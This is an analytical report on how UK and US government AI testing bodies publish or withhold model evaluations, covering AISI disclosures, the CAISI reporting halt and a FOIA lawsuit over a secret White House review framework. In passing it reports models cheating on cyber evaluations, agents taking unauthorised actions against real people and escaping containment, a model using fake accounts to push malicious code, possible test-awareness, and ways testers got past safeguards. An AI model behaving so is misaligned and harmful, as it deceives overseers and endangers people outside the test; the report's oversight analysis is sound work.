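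Finally, staff must decide whether a score is safe to publish without the method behind it. A score is usually much less dangerous than a prompt, but a ranking of named models could show criminals which one to use. The o1 report also gives a finding without its method. Testers found that an earlier model, o1-preview, could warn users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise them how to avoid this. The report leaves out the advice, but an attacker who read it would learn that it was worth asking o1-preview for it.

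Removing the method from a published summary may offer less protection as AI improves. In October 2026 AISI tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can fill in the missing steps, a summary that was harmless in 2024 might now be enough to reproduce the work. Staff would then have to judge what a reader could do both alone and with a good AI model.

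### Can outsiders check the results?

Critics of secret methods can point out that nobody outside AISI can reproduce a score on private tasks. For example, the o1 report's summary of the cyber tests gives o1's success rate on tasks for people new to cybersecurity work as 46%, while the detailed results and NIST's summary give 36%. The comparison model scored 46%, so a careful reader can work out that this figure was a slip, but no reader can check the 36%, because AISI did not release the tasks. There were only 13 tasks at this level, so the two figures differ by little more than one task.

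Scores also depend heavily on how staff run the test. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools, so staff adapted their own software to help it recover from errors. They warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable a model appeared. It also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the scores alone.

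AISI has responded to the criticism in several ways but has not fully answered it. In April 2024 it released Inspect, the software its staff use to run tests, and later added dozens of ready-made evaluations. Anyone can now build a similar test with their own questions. The US institute used Inspect to run its hacking challenges on o1, so publication saved another government some work. Inspect does not include AISI's private questions, so outsiders can check the approach but not a particular score.

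AISI also publishes papers on its methods, such as how to grade answers and how to get the best performance out of a model. It was fairly open about weaknesses in its first results. Staff disclosed that their automated grader almost never accepted a wrong answer, but that in judging which answers were partly correct, it agreed with human graders much less than the humans agreed with one another. They also reported that models did about equally well on private and public challenges, which suggested that the models had not simply memorised the public solutions.

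Joint tests let another government examine AISI's methods without AISI publishing them. AISI has worked with the US on tests of o1 and Kimi K3, and in July 2025 it took part in an international exercise on testing AI agents. Foreign testers can find mistakes that AISI's staff miss, but the public still has to trust that those testers looked carefully. US participation also depends on political decisions in Washington.

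AISI's old test questions would be the easiest thing to release. AISI keeps tasks private partly to stop developers from training models on them, which would inflate the scores. Once models can solve nearly all of a set, the set no longer distinguishes between models, and that reason for keeping it private no longer applies. A later version of Mythos has already completed all of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. AISI could publish the older sets after checking that they would not teach anyone a dangerous skill, and researchers could then judge whether its past scores were fair.

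### Access that can be refused

AISI can publish findings that a developer dislikes. In 2026, it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside a cyber test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The disclosure was embarrassing for AISI too, because its own security had failed to contain the agents.

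AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. If they could tell, the improvement might not last outside the laboratory. Publication let outside researchers see that the question was still open.

On 28 September 2026 AISI published another unwelcome finding. In its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried more often than earlier OpenAI models to tamper with software that other people rely on.

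These cases show only that AISI sometimes publishes bad news. Outsiders cannot tell how many findings it has softened or dropped to stay on good terms with a company, and its policy expressly protects proprietary information. Companies may also restrict what other evaluators say. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, the MP Liam Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator, whom he did not name, published about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

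AISI's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026. Anthropic reportedly did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had left AISI out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

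Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners abroad. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

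Despite the request, AISI could still examine Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models after their release, as it had done with the five unnamed models in 2024, but probably without the special versions that have reduced safeguards. It could not do this for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to a set of US organisations. None of the four models appears in a title on AISI's list of posts up to 26 October. This is weak evidence of harm, because AISI may have tested them without publishing or may not have finished.

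By 11 October the US had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, though they were still not required to.

The episode is worrying because AISI can lose access to a model through a decision in another country that has nothing to do with AISI's own conduct. Nothing in the official's explanation suggests that the US was punishing AISI for what it had published.

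On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed letting independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. If this became law, testers would depend less on developers' goodwill, but Burnham offered it as the start of an international conversation.

### Advice to ministers and requests from the public

Burnham announced the proposal while releasing advice from AISI. According to its official page, AISI's four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November and was published the next day. In it, AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. AISI also described "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace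 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The letter is some evidence that officials can give ministers frank warnings in a document the public will read. The evidence is limited because the letter arrived the day before a parliamentary hearing, so it may well have been written for publication. It was also about the technology in general and did not criticise a named company. AISI's advice to individual developers mostly reaches the public as general lessons, such as its 2025 account of working with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security.

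Members of the public can also request information about AISI under the Freedom of Information Act, through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In September 2024 someone asked about an invitation-only conference that AISI was organising in San Francisco, including who the guests were, how AISI had chosen them and how much public money it would spend. DSIT's *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024) records that the department replied within a week and released part of the information. The request was about an event, so it does not show how DSIT would handle a request for a test report.

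A request for a test report would be much harder to win. Section 41 could protect what a developer had told AISI in confidence but, as with the Home Office's error rates, probably not the scores that AISI staff produced. The department could try to withhold the scores under section 43. The Act also has qualified exemptions for unfinished research that an authority plans to publish, if early release would cause harm, and for information whose release would endanger people's health or safety.

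AISI's work with the intelligence agencies would be the hardest to obtain. AISI has argued that government testers can contribute something that private testers cannot, because they can use national security information in their evaluations. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the absolute exemption in section 23 could cover a report that drew on the centre's work.

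A requester might do better to ask for figures than for reports. The department could say how many models AISI had tested before release, how many of those tests led to a published result, and how often a developer had asked for changes to a draft. These figures would not help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, and together they would show how much of AISI's work the public does not see.

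## Why the US AI testing centre stopped publishing

While AISI began publishing critical findings about named American models, its US counterpart, CAISI, published almost nothing about them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had released full reports on only two American models, both in 2024. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, but it kept publishing reports on Chinese models.

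### The public record

The table lists the models on which the centre has released an evaluation since 2024.

| Date | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (with the UK) | Anthropic | US |
| December 2024 | o1 (with the UK) | OpenAI | US |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | China |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
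| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK) | Moonshot AI | China |
| After mid-August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

Every report since the centre was renamed in June 2025 has been about a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The public has learned a little about American models in other ways. For example, testers found that they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

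There is an innocent explanation for the pattern. The Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI can test them without the developer's permission or a promise of confidentiality. American developers lend CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily and can stop.

The centre also has a reason to prefer reports on foreign rivals. In May 2026 its parent institute, NIST, described it as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government, and said the centre's agreements were partly meant to provide a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Given those two roles, the centre gains more from publishing a competitor's weaknesses than a partner's.

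### The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the centre released on 1 May 2026 shows how much it could publish when it chose to. CAISI (2026) compared the model with three American models on nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | What models had to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
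|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Reason about expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer hard science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
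| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Staff calculated the overall score with a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken different exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and each additional 200 points of ability roughly triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

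CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the best American models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Readers can work out the source of this disagreement because the centre published its method and each score. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Staff weighted the five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among these nine, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. A buyer who needed a model for calculations could reasonably ignore the eight-month figure.

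The evaluation has other weaknesses. Outsiders cannot repeat the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, or PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Staff ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of its score. They also warned that their SWE-Bench Verified results tend to be lower than other testers'. OpenAI had already said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training, as Epoch AI has reported.

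CAISI took some care to prevent bias. It chose its tests before it knew the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a finding that favoured DeepSeek. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where staff could compare costs. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. By contrast, the centre's 2025 report had found that earlier DeepSeek models did worse than leading American ones on both cost and ability across 19 tests, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

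### The agreements of May 2026

Four days after the DeepSeek report, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The department had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan. SecureWorld identifies those earlier agreements as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

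The agreements allow testing before and after release, and joint research. In its announcement, NIST stressed information sharing and voluntary product improvements, and did not mention publishing results.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff can use secret knowledge, such as what a hostile state already knows how to do, to judge whether a model would add to that state's capabilities. But this makes the results harder for outsiders to obtain, because an agency can withhold properly classified findings under FOIA's Exemption 1. Without classification, it could not easily withhold scores its own staff produced by claiming they were a company's confidential information.

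By 11 May the link to the announcement led to an error message, and later to the centre's home page, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the centre had been instructed to take the announcement down while the White House worked out an executive order on AI (*How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, 2026). Axios did not report who gave the instruction.

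NIST's list of the centre's publications still omits the announcement. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* predicted that both critics and supporters of US policy would see the removal as a sign of disagreement inside the government, because the announcement had been good news and nobody explained its removal.

### The order to stop

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three months later, his office asked American developers not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The *Journal* linked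 the instruction to CAISI to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

The executive order, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, gave the centre no role. It assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials believed this duplicated CAISI's existing work, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal*. The White House did not explain the pause. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

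One objection came from Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican Party, who wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His main examples were the two DeepSeek reports, which he valued because they helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

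OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the *Journal*'s story. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI.

### What continued after June

In practice, the halt did not stop reports on Chinese models. On 17 July the centre released a summary and a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its safeguards allowed it to help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison, though it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models.

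Six days later, and only a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the British and American testers published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, they gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

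The second test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given a way in.

The text of the joint study does not name those leading American models. Less than three months earlier, CAISI's DeepSeek report had given hacking scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name.

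The centre has stopped publishing the results of its tests of American models but still publishes other work, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's list includes an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a model Z.ai released on 14 August, and two pieces of guidance under the centre's new name, CAISSI. One is about preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. The other is a draft on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives people, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

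The centre's leadership has been unstable throughout. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job in April 2026 after four days, when White House officials raised concerns about Burns's ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. ABC News reports that some people think working more closely with the White House could bring the centre prominence and money, which it needs because its budget is $10 million a year. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

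The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. It said in a statement that the president had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his science advisers to report on risks. Neither measure explains why the public reports stopped. The White House has also not published the testing framework it completed in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

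### The case for the halt

The security argument against publishing is that a ranking of named models could show attackers which one to use. A hostile state could also use the ranking to choose which company's model to steal, and would learn most from scores for models that are not yet on sale. The risk has grown as models have become more capable, so the kind of report that was harmless in 2024 may not be harmless now.

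The earlier reports give this argument limited support. The DeepSeek report ranked American models by hacking ability, with GPT-5.5 far ahead of the others. But it contained no attack methods, and GPT-5.5 was already publicly available. AISI had also published its own evaluation of that model. The two 2024 reports on American models gave more detail, but the one on o1 appeared 13 days after the model's release, so it could not have helped anyone choose an unreleased model to steal. The centre could have kept publishing reports after release without harming security.

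The decision to keep publishing reports on Chinese models is harder to reconcile with the official reason. An attacker who wants help from GPT-5.5 must get past safeguards that OpenAI can strengthen, and OpenAI can close the attacker's account. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, so nobody can recall them, and anyone who runs them on their own computers can remove their safeguards. Yet after June the government told the public that both would help develop attacks and which was better at it. If such findings were too dangerous to publish, the reports on Chinese models should have stopped first.

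An official could answer that attackers learn little from a report on a Chinese model, because they can download the model and test it themselves, while American companies considering it get a warning. That is a fair reason to publish those reports, but it applies almost as well to any American model on general sale. Attackers can test those models too, although usually not with the safeguards switched off.

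The joint study of Kimi K3 suggests a less drastic solution than ending publication. It showed how far ahead the best American models were without giving attackers their names. The testers could publish results on American models without naming them, as AISI did with its first five, though customers would still not know which product had which weakness.

A separate argument is that companies share more when they expect confidentiality. The timing of some agreements fits this. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up after the centre had published no report on an American model for about 17 months, and they may have expected that to continue. However, OpenAI and Anthropic began working with the centre when it was still publishing such reports, and both still had agreements in 2026. Companies also have other reasons to take part, since testing helps them find weaknesses and makes them look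 responsible. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much confidentiality mattered.

Some federal officials worry that a government office holding unreleased models could attract foreign spies. This is a reason to protect the models well or to have fewer people handle them, but publishing test results after a model's release adds little to that risk.

### What the public loses

A state government that wants a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefits can read that GLM-5.2 has weak safeguards in some areas. But its shortlist will probably consist of American products, and the centre has published no report on those since 2024. The state must run its own tests, usually without the centre's special access, or rely on what the developers choose to publish. Federal agencies are better off because the centre has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for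 the government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI.

Allied governments lose less from the end of publication than state officials, hospitals, researchers and others outside their circle, because governments that trust each other can avoid repeating work by cooperating privately. The British and American testers had worked together before, but in the summer of 2026 they examined GLM-5.2 separately and each published a report in July. The duplication was a useful check, because both found the model's hacking skills about equal to those of Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, the British tester, AISI, placed it nearer to Opus 4.5, which was three months older than Opus 4.6. The two bodies then tested Kimi K3 together.

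Secrecy also prevents outsiders from ruling out political favouritism. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called that designation "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. The centre tests models from Anthropic and its American rivals, and now reports informally to the White House. Its staff may be fair, but outsiders would not find out if they softened a finding about one company or exaggerated one about another.

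The reports that outsiders can check suggest that the staff are competent. The DeepSeek evaluation included a result that was inconvenient for American companies, and AISI's separate work on GLM-5.2 broadly agreed with CAISI's. But a body can mislead by what it leaves out, even if every report it releases is accurate. Readers of these eight evaluations would learn far more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most of them use.

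### Do companies act on published findings?

Publishing findings is less useful if companies ignore them. Researchers at the Belfer Center examined 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and independent testers published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that could signal a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the researchers' test for significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response.

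The figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company counted as responding only if it announced a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding for it. A developer that quietly fixed the fault, as its lawyers may prefer, would appear among the 154. The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

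These results weaken the claim that publishing a finding is enough to make a company act on it. But they do not show that private reports work any better, so they give the halt only limited support. Confidential testing has led to at least some fixes, as with Anthropic's safeguards, but nobody can calculate what share of findings gets fixed without knowing how many the testers passed on. The centre could supply that figure by publishing, each year, how many serious weaknesses it had reported to American developers and how many of them it had confirmed as fixed. The Belfer researchers go further and recommend formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up checks, like those that regulators of food, drugs and transport already apply.

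## The US framework for reviewing AI models before release

While the White House was halting CAISI's reports on American models, it was building a separate process for reviewing such models before release. Most of the bodies described so far publish the rules they work under, but the White House has published neither the rules of this process nor an explanation of its legal basis. By early November 2026, a lawsuit had produced little except blacked-out pages.

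### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. His administration had revoked the previous president's AI order on its first day in office. An article on Mondaq attributes the change in policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for deciding which models count as a "covered frontier model" and to draw up a voluntary framework with developers. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the framework, a developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model, and selected "trusted partners" could then use it before its general release. The order does not classify the framework itself. It also states that the framework is not a mandatory licensing requirement,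 as Fortune (2026) reported.

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and fix software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, but did not identify the participating companies or its legal authority.

### The export control order

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive technology, sent Anthropic a mandatory directive and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The department had never before used its export control authority to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

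The stated reason was national security. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which builds software for litigators using frontier models and lost access to both of Anthropic's. In a declaration for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, he said that Legion had received no notice, and that neither the directive nor any public statement gave the criteria for the decision. Legion sued the government on 23 June.

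An undisclosed set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. The government had requested this limit without issuing a public order.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Security concerns may fully explain the directive. But unless the criteria are known, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation, and the government cannot easily prove that it acted for good reasons, even if it did.

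### What officials have said about the framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was complete. The official would not describe its contents, saying that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Only companies in the process would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among these companies. Earlier, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

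The public knows the framework's contents through people the White House briefed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) collects their accounts, mostly from Axios. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not clearly define which capabilities are advanced or what could threaten national security. It excludes open models, such as the Chinese ones that CAISI still reports on. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs each use. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

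Fortune reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer mattered to the UK's AISI after ONCD's September request to American companies.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to ONCD, the White House science office (OSTP), BIS and the Treasury. It asked for the text of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of participating companies, and the legal authority for both programmes. It also asked for a quick response. ONCD replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

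The nonprofit sued on 1 September and asked the court to order an answer by the end of the month. It argued that the records would soon be useless, because developers release new models every few weeks and each may go through the review. It also argued that Congress was about to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. An administration official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without that law.

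OSTP answered within two weeks with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), readers learned little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September, in a joint status report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, any GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for the two programmes. On 30 October, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it was withholding all 30 records they had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had made in September.

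ONCD and OSTP are both White House offices, but they answered as agencies that FOIA covers, so moving the review into the White House did not shield it from FOIA requests. Moving it to a purely advisory unit might have. The agencies also had to supply a Vaughn index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes.

| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
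|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a covered model early | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential company information) |

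None of the entries describes terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, so it is unclear whether companies received any in writing.

### Is the framework working law?

Exemption 5 is the government's weakest ground for withholding the framework, because the framework no longer looks like advice given before a decision. By 3 August an official was calling it complete, and the next day staff were explaining it to the companies that would follow it. If officials now use it to decide which models to review and who gets early access, it is working law, like the labour board's memos dismissing complaints. The government has probably also waived the deliberative process privilege by showing the framework to those companies.

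FOIA's duty to publish covers statements of policy, which need not bind anyone, so it could apply to a voluntary framework. The government could reply that the framework orders nobody to do anything, and the D.C. Circuit reasoned in a similar way when it let the Justice Department withhold most of its legal opinions. But those opinions advise other agencies, which then make their own decisions. Here the government wrote the rules and applies them itself, and the result determines which organisations can use a powerful product before their rivals.

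The agencies also claim the presidential communications privilege, which is broader because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. It covers advice between the president and close advisers. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because the White House had circulated it well beyond that circle. Officials have gone further with the AI framework by showing it to private companies.

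Winning this argument will not be enough for Protect Democracy to get the framework. The working law doctrine overrides only Exemption 5, and an agency can withhold even a rule it applies every day if the rule is properly classified.

### Is the framework a security secret?

ONCD's letter says that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Judges usually defer to such predictions if the agency explains them in plausible detail. The government can make a serious case, because a description of the review might reveal which kinds of attack officials fear most, or how developers store a model that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.

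The document's history makes it harder to believe that the framework is classified. The executive order did not call for a classified framework, and on 3 August an official referred to it as unclassified. Protect Democracy relies on that remark, but it may count for little in court because judges look for an official disclosure on the record. The August briefing does not settle the question either, because the government can show classified papers to company staff who hold security clearances.

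Officials may have classified the framework later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if the government has not officially released the information and a senior official takes personal responsibility. If officials classified the framework before the briefing, the court would want to know why a colleague thought otherwise, and if they did it after the request, what had changed. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, though a plaintiff can rarely prove such a motive.

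The agencies base their Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 Act, which Protect Democracy wanted Congress to debate with access to the records. The Act requires the government to withhold "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share under it. A threat indicator is technical information such as a newly found software flaw or the signs of an attack. This protection fits the reports that companies send to GOLD EAGLE, but it fits the framework badly because officials wrote that document and gave it to the companies. The Act seems to be the wrong basis for withholding the seven pages unless they repeat something a company reported about a particular threat.

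### The missing legal basis

The government withholds the draft executive order under Exemption 5 alone, so it does not claim that its legal authority is a security secret. Such a claim would be hard to defend, because naming a statute does not help an attacker. Even in the case of the drone strike in Yemen, a court ordered the release of much of the legal analysis while other details stayed secret.

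Exemption 5 is a strong ground for withholding the draft itself, which is unsigned, predates the final order by nine days, and contains an exchange with government lawyers. The Office of Legal Counsel's advice normally stays protected unless an agency adopts its reasoning, and the administration has not publicly cited such advice to defend the framework.

The index cites a draft from May as the record covering the legal basis of both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Officials finished the framework in late July, so the draft cannot explain the authority for it. Either the agencies wrote no later analysis, or their search missed it. Protect Democracy also argues that the 2015 Act cannot supply that authority, because it protects companies that share information but does not authorise anyone to set up a clearinghouse.

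The government can reasonably answer that it needs no special statute to invite companies to cooperate, and CAISI tests models on that basis. But this answer depends on companies being free to refuse without consequences, and the June directive gives them reason to wonder whether they are. The framework's text might show whether a developer that declines loses anything. The administration could also publish a page explaining its authority in its own words, which would inform the public without disclosing its lawyers' advice.

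### The names of the trusted partners

The government's best claim concerns the 28 messages. It says it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD for national security purposes. A customer list is a standard example of the confidential commercial information that Exemption 4 protects. There is also a security argument, because a list of organisations with early access to a model that can break into computer systems would help thieves find it.

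These arguments justify withholding the names, but not obviously the rest of the 46 pages. Which organisations ONCD cleared, how many it turned down and what conditions it set are the government's own decisions, even if a company proposed the candidates. The messages begin on 25 June, when the export controls on Mythos 5 were still in force and the framework was five weeks from completion, so officials were choosing who could have advanced models before they had finished writing the rules. The early messages might show what criteria they used instead.

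### Which parts could the agencies release?

The agencies say they cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to accept in the case of the framework, because the published executive order already describes the 30 days of government access and the trusted partners, and any passage that repeats the order cannot be secret.

Protect Democracy has made it easier to separate exempt material from the rest by saying that it does not want the classified benchmarks or the thresholds that trigger a review. Its original request, *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), asked the agencies to estimate how much of any mixed document was exempt and how that material was spread through the text. That information would help a judge far more than a statement that nothing can be released.

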